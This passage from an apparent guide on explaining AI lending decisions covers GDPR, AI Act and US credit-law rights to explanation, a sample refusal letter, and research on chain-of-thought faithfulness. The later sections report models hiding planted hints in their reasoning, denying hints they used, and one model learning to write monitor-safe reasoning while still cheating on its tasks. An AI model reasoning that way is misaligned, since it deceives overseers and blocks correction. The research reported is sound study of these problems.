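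An answer with a source and a handover might read, "Yes, you can repay your loan in January without a fee. Clause 8 of your agreement says: 'If you repay within 24 months of your start date, we charge £300.' Your start date was 3 March 2025." A button below the answer passes the question to staff.

The general warning needs no testing and never goes out of date. It is a reasonable fallback for unusual questions the lender has not tested. But here it gives the customer no specific reason to doubt this answer and nowhere to check it.

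From the statement of confidence, the user learns that answers on this subject are risky and what to do. The statement also works when there is no document to quote, such as when she asks how much interest she would save by paying more each month. But the same statement would appear beside a correct answer about fees, so she has to call whether the answer is right or wrong.

Only the version with the source lets her find the mistake herself, because January is less than 24 months after March 2025. It is the best of the three for fees, as long as the system quotes the right clause. If it quotes a clause from an older agreement, the wrong answer will look better supported than it would with no source. The button is there because some customers won't do the sum. The lender could also have ordinary software compare the dates before the chatbot replies, so that the customer never sees the wrong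 answer.

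## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A customer who doubts the chatbot's answer about a fee can call the lender before she acts on it. A refused loan applicant had no chance to question the summary that the lender's second system wrote about her, because she never saw it and heard nothing until the lender had decided. An explanation is useful to her if it helps her find a mistake, contest the decision, or change something before she applies again.

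### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. One of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person affected by such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it does. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her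 credit was very good. But according to the Austrian court that referred the case, the real assessment had treated her as unable to afford the contract.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot avoid explaining its system because the system is complicated. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet described to CK, the company has to explain the difference.

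An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula and a year of other people's scores, so that she could check the company's explanation. The CJEU did not require that much disclosure, but a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The lender therefore cannot refuse to explain its decision simply by saying that its supplier's model is confidential.

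CK had won her case against the company in October 2019, more than five years before this ruling. Few people would persist that long over a small loan, so most applicants will depend on what the lender tells them in its first letter.

Whether the lender's applicant has this right depends on what the loan officer does. In an earlier case, the CJEU held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. If loan officers accept nearly every recommendation without opening the file, the recommendation probably counts as the decision, even if an officer signs the letter. If an officer reads the file and decides for herself, Article 15(1)(h) may not apply.

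The applicant can still ask for the personal data the lender holds about her. The CJEU noted that this includes a credit profile a company has generated itself, so it probably includes the model's summary of her file. That summary may be more useful to her than any account of the system's logic, because she would immediately spot a mistake such as a £4,200 loan she never took out.

All of this applies to the lender's customers in Ireland. Britain has its own version of the GDPR, and the 2025 ruling does not bind British courts.

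### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act gives affected persons two further rights when a company uses a high-risk system such as the lender's summariser. The first is the right to the notice described earlier, which is in the AI Act Service Desk's official online text of *Article 26*.

The second is a right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* entitles a person to a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can apply even when a loan officer made the final decision, as long as the lender based it on the system's output.

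Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR already provides a similar right. That is true of fully automated refusals, but many lenders will keep a person involved. Their applicants may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR, so Article 86 could matter most to them.

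It is less clear when applicants can start using Article 86. The European Parliament and Council postponed the notice duty to 2 December 2027 but did not mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter. An unofficial edition of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, still lists 2 August 2026 as its start date. But the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so the most natural reading is that Article 86 has no practical effect before 2 December 2027. On that reading, applicants may have to wait longer if the lender's system is older and unchanged, because the high-risk rules generally exempt such systems. A court could read the dates differently.

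BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, calls for official guidelines on Article 86. BEUC wants companies to explain serious decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain. It also wants explanations to reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as a lack of human oversight. These proposals go further than the wording of Article 86, but the lender could meet much of what BEUC wants by telling the applicant what the loan officer checked.

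### Specific reasons under American credit law

American law has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s, whether or not they use AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

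The reasons must be the principal ones that the lender actually relied on. The lender cannot just tell an applicant that she failed to meet internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also allows a lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how it counted against her. She may therefore learn what the problem was but not how to fix it. If the lender used a credit report, a separate law requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and tell her how to get a free copy and dispute errors.

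The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, applied them to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it warned that a lender cannot use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest item on a sample form is not enough if that item does not reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of how she spends may have to identify the spending rather than just write "purchasing history". The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of any circular before citing it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, not from the circulars.

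| Law | When a refused applicant can use it | What she can get | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A system made the decision, or the lender drew strongly on its score | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Now |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | A listed high-risk system made the decision or helped make it | Notice that the lender uses the system | 2 December 2027 |
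| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender relied on such a system's output, the effect on her is serious, and no other EU law gives her the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably no effect before 2 December 2027 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender in the United States refused her credit, with or without AI | The specific principal reasons | Now |

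### Which explanations help people find mistakes

A lender can satisfy these laws and still send a letter that does not help the applicant notice a mistake. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested four kinds of explanation on 8,860 UK adults. Each participant imagined making five credit applications and accepted or challenged each decision. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm deciding the applications could make errors, and paid them for correct answers.

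The algorithm was a decision tree, which is much simpler than a foundation model. It sorted applicants by a short series of questions about things like late payments. The researchers built it from credit files to predict who would miss a payment within a year.

Two of the five decisions were correct, one an acceptance and one a refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals. One used wrong data, a debt collection account that appeared in the explanation but not in the applicant's profile. The other two came from flawed logic. In one, the algorithm looked only at debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000. In the other, it ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

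Participants saw the same applicants and decisions, but each received only one of these explanations:

- **Data list:** all the data available to the algorithm, whether it used them or not, with their sources and the averages for past applicants.
- **Factors:** only the data that the algorithm used, with the importance of each item and whether it helped or hurt the application.
- **Combined:** the factors, with their sources and averages.
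- **Combined with rule:** the same, plus the exact rule that produced the decision.

The table shows the percentage of participants who judged each decision correctly, followed by what they thought of the explanation. Some figures are sums of rounded numbers and may be off by a point.

| | Data list | Factors | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
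| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal based too heavily on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored relevant factors | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |
| Thought the information was sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |

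The data list was best for spotting flawed logic but slightly worse than the factors for spotting wrong data. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident, but their judgement was worse on average. Adding the exact rule harmed judgement the most, cutting the share who challenged the refusal that relied too heavily on one factor from 71% to 59%.

Belton and colleagues suggest that a wrong entry is harder to spot in a longer list, and that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether the algorithm followed it but forget to ask whether the logic makes sense. The experiment could not confirm either idea. Poor wording may also have contributed. In one letter reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the rule was to accept an applicant whose number of debt collection accounts "is less than 0.5", when "none" would have been clearer.

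The data list did better overall partly because two of the three wrongful refusals involved flawed logic. Compared with the factors, it raised the share of people who challenged those two by an average of 8.5 percentage points, and lowered the share who challenged the third, which involved wrong data, by 2 points. People shown the factors would therefore challenge more wrongful refusals if more than about 81% of those refusals came from wrong data. A language model that reads scanned bank statements could well produce such a mix, because it can misread a figure that a conventional credit model would have received correctly. Before choosing a format, the lender should use its own complaints and tests to find out which kind of error is more common.

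### Why software developers should not write the letter alone

*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Beyond SHAP and Anchors*) gives the lender reasons not to leave the letter to whoever built the summariser. The researchers asked 194 graduate students on a software and machine learning course to explain a medical device to the people who would use it or be screened by it. Most of the students had some experience in data science or software engineering, from a job, an internship or research.

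The imaginary device examined photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and graded the disease from 0 to 4. Each student wrote a general explanation of the device and an explanation of a single result, which took about eight hours in all. They had already attended lectures and a lab session on explaining AI, which mostly covered technical methods.

In the first experiment, 124 students received a written policy on explanations. Some got one sentence and others got a detailed list of requirements, and the stated purpose also varied. The students assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grades. In the second, 70 students all received the detailed requirements and lost marks for ignoring them. They also knew the general explanation was for nurses or volunteers and the explanation of a single result was for a patient.

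The researchers scored the work against nine requirements, using a standard formula to check whether a 13- or 14-year-old could read it. Separately, they looked for four common faults: explanations that even an expert could not interpret, that required knowledge of machine learning, that required medical knowledge, or that ignored how people would use the device.

The wording of the policy made almost no difference. Grading improved compliance with most requirements, but only 20% of the students in the second experiment reported which personal data the device had used, and 47% gave a way to report misuse or harm. Across both experiments, only four explanations of a single result passed the reading test. The researchers judged that 88% of the explanations would probably make no sense to someone who didn't know machine learning, and grading did not improve this. One student printed the SHAP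 values for the top row of pixels in the photograph as a list of numbers.

A few students did well. One told the patient the name of the condition, explained that it could cause blindness, and advised an urgent visit to an eye specialist.

No patients or nurses read the explanations, so the results depend on the researchers' judgement. Developers at a medical company would also know more about medicine than the students, or have colleagues who do. Still, the students tended to leave out which personal data was used and how to complain, two of the things a refused loan applicant most needs to know. At the lender, someone who handles complaints should write the letter, and the developer should check that it describes the system correctly.

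### A refusal letter the lender could send

Suppose an applicant asks to borrow £6,000 over three years. She takes home £2,000 a month and already pays £620 a month towards debts. The new loan would cost another £200 a month. The lender's written rule caps a customer's debt payments at 40% of take-home pay, and hers would be 41%. The language model summarised her documents and recommended refusal. A loan officer then checked the figures, applied the rule and considered whether to make an exception.

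The lender could write:

> We have decided not to offer you the loan of £6,000 that you applied for on 24 November 2026.
>
> **Our reason.** With this loan, your debt payments would be 41% of your take-home pay (£820 out of £2,000 a month). We do not lend if they would be more than 40%.
>
> **The figures we used.** Your take-home pay is £2,000 a month (payslips, August to October). You pay £420 a month on your car loan (bank statement, page 2) and £200 a month on your credit card (bank statement, page 3). The new loan would add £200 a month. Our rule does not take your savings or past repayments into account.
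>
> **How we decided.** An AI system read your application form, payslips, bank statements and covering letter. It wrote a summary and recommended refusal. Our loan officer, Priya Shah, checked the figures above against your documents and made the decision. She considered the £1,500 of savings you mentioned, but did not think it was enough to justify an exception.
>
> **What would have changed the result.** You would have met this rule if you had asked for £5,400 over three years, or if your take-home pay had been £2,050 a month. We would still have to check any new application in full.
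>
> **If you disagree.** You can reply to this letter if a figure is wrong, or if our rule leaves out something important about your finances. You do not need to know how our AI system works. Another loan officer will then look at your original documents without using the AI summary. You can also ask us for a copy of that summary. If you are still unhappy, you can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

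The letter is truthful only if the lender's records support it. If the officer approved the recommendation without opening the bank statements, the lender cannot say that she checked them. The officer should therefore note, when she makes the decision, which pages she looked at and why she refused to make an exception. She should also apply the 40% rule before she sees the model's recommendation. Otherwise the recommendation might make her less willing to consider an exception, and the lender could not explain how much it had influenced her.

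The lender must also check the last few figures before it promises anything. If the applicant had also failed a second rule, such as a minimum time in her job, a smaller loan would not have helped her, and the lender would have to give both reasons.

The letter states the exact rule because the applicant needs it to work out how much less to borrow, and a European court may well expect the lender to disclose it. However, people in the FCA experiment were worst at judging flawed logic when they were shown such a rule. Mentioning what the rule leaves out and inviting the applicant to question it may reduce this harm. Belton and colleagues did not test this combination, so the lender should try it on some applicants first.

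The letters in the FCA experiment said the company would reconsider only if participants gave a "valid, appropriate reason". That wording could discourage an applicant who suspects a mistake but cannot yet prove it. With the lender's letter, the applicant only has to point out a wrong figure or a missing fact, and staff investigate.

### Why asking the model afterwards is not enough

It would be quicker to give the language model the file and the decision and ask, "Why did we refuse this application?" The model will nearly always produce a reasonable-sounding answer. Suppose it replies that the applicant has been in her job for only eight months. This is true, and some lenders would care, but it had nothing to do with the 40% rule. If the lender put that reason in the letter, she might wait a year, apply again with the same debts and income, and be refused again.

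The model has no information about why the officer refused an exception unless someone recorded her reasons and included them in its input. The explanation it generates for its own recommendation is also unreliable, because the stated reasons may not be what caused the output. Two members of staff who ask the same question may get different answers, leaving the lender to choose the one that sounds best. In CK's case, the Austrian court saw clear signs that the company's account of her assessment did not match the actual assessment. A lender that sends applicants reasons made up after the decision risks the same mismatch, and in the United States it would risk giving reasons it had not relied on.

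The lender can check a proposed reason against the rule. If the applicant had been in her job for three years instead of eight months, her debt payments would still come to 41% of her pay, so that reason is wrong. If the loan were £5,400, they would come to 40%, and she would pass.

The lender cannot make this check if it has no rule and follows the model's overall assessment of the file. It could change one fact at a time and rerun the model to see what tends to affect the recommendation, but it could not state a principle that the model had applied. The CJEU has ruled that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, though it has yet to apply this to a language model. Until it does, the safer course is to use the model to find and summarise the evidence, and to refuse people only for reasons that a loan officer can write down. The model can then help put those reasons into plain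 English, as long as the officer checks its draft against her notes.

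## How far a model's own account and its internals can explain an output

Even if the lender never sends the model's own reasons to applicants, its loan officers will read them. Suppose the summariser writes, "Recommend refusal: debt payments are high for this income." An officer can treat that sentence as an argument to check or as a report of what led the model to its recommendation, and it may be much more reliable for one of these uses than for the other.

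A justification gives reasons why an answer is right, while a faithful explanation reports what caused the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate to each other. It need not report every calculation.

If the applicant's debt payments are 41% of her pay, above the lender's limit of 40%, the summariser's sentence is a sound justification. But it is unfaithful if the model would have recommended approval on the same figures had her covering letter contained fewer spelling mistakes, because it omits the effect of her spelling. An officer who checks only the figures won't discover this, and the model might then recommend rejecting a later applicant who has low debts but spells badly.

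### Planting a hint

Most current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. Researchers usually cannot observe what caused an answer, so to test whether this reasoning is faithful they add a cause of their own:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
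3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

mention rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and supported whatever option they had picked. Turpin and colleagues also found that models justified answers that fitted social stereotypes without mentioning the stereotype, which is the kind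 of influence a lender most needs to detect.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two models that had this training. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models have written "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one.

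*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard, unaltered test questions with no planted hints. One common sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. The lender can easily check for this by asking "Should we approve this loan?" and "Should we refuse this loan?" about the same file. If the model says yes to both and gives good reasons each time, those reasons did not determine its answers.

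### What the 2026 tests found

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers, and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases, and the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

These rates look much better than Anthropic's, but the two tests differ. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly double its 39% in Anthropic's test. Young used more explicit hints and counted more kinds of remark as a mention, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Grading the same reasoning a second way gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a model's reasoning is faithful in general. Comparisons within the test are more informative, and the kind of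 hint made a large difference.

| What the hint told the model | How often the reasoning mentioned it |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

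Models mentioned hints that suggested rule-breaking more often than hints that applied social pressure. Covering letters often apply social pressure. An applicant is much more likely to write "my previous bank always considered me an excellent customer" than to claim to have stolen the lender's approval criteria.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, using a rough keyword count. The hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in the final answer only about 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A lender that stores only the final recommendation may be discarding the better record. It should keep the full reasoning if the developer provides it, though some provide only a summary.

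Whether a model discloses that a hint shaped its answer also depends on where the hint comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 downloadable models with hints about what a person would like to hear, such as the person's political views. The hints appeared either in the user's message or, in identical words, in a document returned by a software tool. When the answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to state in its reasoning that it was tailoring the answer if the hint came from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models were also less likely to state this when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when they read a plain summary of it.

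A lender's model receives its evidence in this form, as bank statements and letters that software has fetched. Changing the system prompt is not an easy remedy. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15 models, in some cases only because reporting got worse for users' messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues tested opinions and advice, so the size of the effect on loan files is unknown.

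The lender can measure how often the model's reasoning leaves out what changed its recommendation, using 100 applications that the model recommended refusing. Staff add the sentence about the previous bank to each covering letter and run both versions several times, because a recommendation can also change by chance. Suppose the sentence turns 20 refusals into approvals, and the reasoning mentions it in five of those cases. In the other 15, an officer who read the reasoning carefully would not learn what changed the recommendation.

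### An omission may not be a falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A model does many things in parallel, so any account in ordinary prose has to leave most of them out, but what it includes may still be accurate.

They tested this on small models. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in some. In those cases, the reasoning had mattered to the answer even though it omitted the hint. They also had the models reason about the same question many times. When the hint was about a professor, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made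 little difference when the hint was in data tags or visual marks.

The objection is correct that a missing hint does not make the rest of the reasoning false. But this is less reassuring to a lender than to researchers, because an applicant receives one letter, not sixteen. If the omitted factor decided her case, an accurate account of the lesser factors will lead her to fix the wrong thing.

People, including loan officers, may also rationalise their decisions, but Barez and colleagues argue that others can check a person's account against documents, which businesses often fail to do with a model's account. They also point out that training can teach a model to keep its aims out of its reasoning. In one experiment they describe, developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, and it learned to write such reasoning while still cheating on its tasks.

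### What written reasoning is still good for

In their playbook for managers, Smith and Luka list chain-of-thought reasoning, confidence signals and citations among the things that help users decide whether to trust an output. But they concede that there are no reliable methods for explaining why a language model produced a particular output. Many researchers make the same unsupported assumption that chain-of-thought reasoning shows how a model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on that assumption.

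There may also be less and less reasoning to read. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The playbook's advice is still reasonable for a reader who treats the reasoning as an argument and checks it. Suppose the summariser writes:

"The applicant pays £420 on her car loan and £200 on her credit card, £520 in total. With £200 for the new loan, this is 36% of her pay. I recommend approval."

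£420 and £200 make £620, so the true figure is 41% and the applicant is over the limit. The officer can spot the error in a few seconds by reading the working, whether or not the model really added the numbers in that order. If she had seen only "Recommend approval", she would have had to do the whole calculation to find it.

An error in a model's reasoning does not always make its answer wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a model that works out one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 in the next step without comment. The officer should therefore redo the sum rather than simply reverse the recommendation.

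A model's reasoning can also reveal a problem more reliably than it can rule one out. If the summariser writes that an applicant's postcode counts against her, the lender has cause for alarm and can investigate, but if it never mentions postcodes, the lender still knows almost nothing about whether they matter. To find out, staff have to change the postcode and run the file again.

### Looking inside the model

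Interpretability researchers study what a model computes so that they don't have to rely on its own account. As a model runs, its internal state is held in long lists of numbers. A single number rarely stands for one idea, because many ideas share the same numbers. Researchers therefore train software to break the lists down into "features", patterns that each appear when the model processes something recognisable, such as Texas or a number close to 60.

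Anthropic used this approach in 2025 to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers built a replacement model, which imitates parts of the original but uses features that people can label. For a given prompt, they graphed how features influenced other features and the output, and included error terms for whatever the replacement failed to capture. They could check a graph by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the answer changed as expected.

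The researchers also studied how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 comes to about 92. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together, these gave 95, which is correct. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school.

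That description is a good justification, since anyone can use it to confirm that the answer is 95, but it is a false explanation of how the model got it. The model had presumably learned from its training text how people describe addition, and learned separately how to add.

A second finding, that the model can work backwards from a suggested answer, is more worrying for a lender. When given a hard trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, the model wrote out several steps ending in 4, one of which gave a cosine as 0.8. The graph showed that it had chosen 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. If an applicant writes "my debts come to about 35% of my pay", the model might do the same and produce a summary with arithmetic that arrives at 35%. The officer can catch this only by recalculating the figure from the bank statements.

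These methods leave most of a model's behaviour unexplained. Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, the graphs captured only part of the computation and took people hours to interpret, and a loan application can run to 60 pages. The lender could not use the method anyway, because it has no access to its model's internals.

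Less ambitious methods answer narrower questions. A probe is a small statistical model that learns to predict one fact from another model's internal state. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites research in which probes predicted whether a model would use a planted hint. They did about as well as a language model that read all of the first model's reasoning, and probes applied after that reasoning was finished did better. A developer could one day use something similar to show a warning such as "This recommendation may depend on the covering letter." The officer would then know to check the letter, though not how it had affected the recommendation.

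Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to say in ordinary language what their features represent, how their internal states affect one another, and which words in a prompt influenced the output. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could partly answer new questions of these kinds. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. This suggests that a model can make some use of access to its own internals, unlike the model that described carrying the 1. However, Li and colleagues took the correct answers for training from existing interpretability methods, so a model trained this way may miss what those methods miss.

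### Whether the limits are permanent

Tan and Liu (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models*, argue that better tools will not remove the obstacles to explaining these models. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters has vastly more possible internal states than people have concepts, so any explanation simple enough to understand must leave nearly everything out. A larger model used as the explainer would itself need explaining. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change an output completely, so an explanation of one answer may not hold for the next. Nobody can trace a behaviour back to particular training documents, because the documents' effects depend on one another and on their order in training. *Foundational values for foundation models* (2026) also describes models' size and depth as limits on how far people can understand them.

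A model's size does not by itself rule out a short, faithful explanation of its output. People can explain why a tyre's pressure rises on a hot day without tracking individual air molecules, and the explanation is faithful because the heat does cause the rise. By Barez and colleagues' standard, a short account of a loan recommendation could also be faithful if a few factors largely determined the recommendation. But if it depended slightly on each of four hundred features of the applicant's file, any short account would be misleading. In practice, the model's sensitivity to wording is a more serious obstacle than its size, because the lender wants an explanation that will still be true if the applicant corrects a typing error and applies again.

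Researchers have since shown a large commercial model working backwards from a hint, which nobody could have done in 2023. Training can help too. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught it to follow the hints and rarely mention them, but four different changes to the training each made it mention them much more often. Developers can also build models that are easier to read, for example by removing most of the connections between their parts. Barez and colleagues note that such models perform worse for their size and would have to be impractically large to match current ones.

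Faithfulness may not improve by itself as models get better. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often it mentioned hints. DeepSeek's newer model mentioned them 89.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for its older one, so training methods seem to matter more than size. A developer that wanted faithful reasoning would have to train and test for it, but developers have more commercial reason to train for correct answers.

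The philosopher Alex John London thinks that people often ask for an explanation when they should ask for evidence that a system works. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) uses the example of aspirin, as the Singapore roundtable later did, to show that medicine's knowledge of causes is often incomplete. Even a convincing theory about a mechanism can be wrong, so doctors have more reason to rely on careful trials showing that a treatment works than on a theory of why it should. By the same reasoning, an accurate and well-tested AI system that nobody can explain may be safer than an explainable but less accurate one. Tan and Liu similarly conclude that trust should rest on extensive testing and honest reports of known failures.

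This argument is strong where testing can show whether the system works, but it fits lending decisions poorly. A patient who takes a pill notices if her headache persists, but nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. The lender can therefore measure its wrongful approvals but not its wrongful refusals. The pill also stays the same from year to year, whereas the lender's model may change with an update. Even a good average record would not tell an applicant whether she was wrongly refused, which is partly why the law entitles many applicants to reasons.

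### Using a model simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a different conclusion from the same difficulties in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation added afterwards must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches on 90% of applications, one applicant in ten gets an explanation that does not fit her case. For decisions with serious consequences, Rudin would use a model that people can read in full, such as a short list of rules or a table of points, because the model itself is then a faithful explanation.

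The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Chen reports the concern that a strict demand for explanations could exclude the most powerful models from the high-risk uses where accuracy matters most. Rudin argues that the loss of accuracy is often small or absent when the data consist of meaningful fields, such as income and missed payments. Her group entered a readable model in a 2018 contest on explaining credit decisions, run by the credit-scoring company FICO, and reported that it was as accurate as the opaque ones.

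The lender, which already has the 40% rule, could use this approach for the decision itself. It could add a few more facts in a table of points. For instance, an applicant might get three points if her debt payments are below 30% of her pay, two for a year without a missed payment and one for two years in the same job. She might need four points to qualify. Both an officer and the applicant could work out the result on paper.

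The lender would then use the language model only to find the figures. That stage remains opaque, but officers can check each figure against the page it came from and look through the file for debts the model missed. The lender would lose whatever the model can infer from the covering letter, some of which may be useful, such as that an applicant missed payments while she was in hospital. An officer can take that into account and write it down.

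The lender can use its past loans to estimate how much a readable rule would cost. Suppose that, out of 1,000 past loans, the points table and the language model would have approved the same number, but 54 of the loans approved by the table went unpaid, compared with 50 of those approved by the model. If each unpaid loan costs £3,000, the readable rule costs £12,000 more. The lender might well pay that for decisions it can explain and defend. However, the comparison covers only people who received loans.

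A readable rule can still be a bad one. In the FCA's experiment, people who saw the exact rule were the worst at noticing when its logic was flawed. But someone who does notice a flaw in a table of points can change one number and know how that will affect every applicant, which no one can do with a language model.

Rudin's approach won't work for the chatbot, because a points table can't produce answers to whatever a customer types. London's approach works better for the chatbot than for loan decisions, because staff can check every test answer about fees against the fee schedule, including answers that customers would never have thought to question.

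## Testing whether an explanation worked

Staff can check the chatbot's answers against the fee schedule, but to learn whether a warning beside an answer helps customers, they have to try it on people and watch what those people do. The same applies to a refusal letter, or to a card that lists the summariser's weak points for loan officers. Asking people whether they found an explanation clear is a poor guide to whether it works, though it is quicker.

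### Why asking people is not enough

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether people's satisfaction can distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. Participants, 189 Americans, chose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to get the most money over their lives. They practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. A third also got a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. Another third got an empty one that only repeated the answer, for example that claiming at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. The rest got no explanation.

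Everyone then did ten new cases without help. People who had read useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 years after none. The advantage over no explanation was less certain than the advantage over empty ones. Yet the two groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them.

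People who did better on the test were also more satisfied with their practice session, whichever explanation they had read. A business could use satisfaction ratings to find customers who are struggling, but not to choose between two explanations. For example, the lender could write to a refused applicant, "We carefully assessed all the information you gave us against our lending criteria." She might rate that sentence highly, even though it contains nothing she can check.

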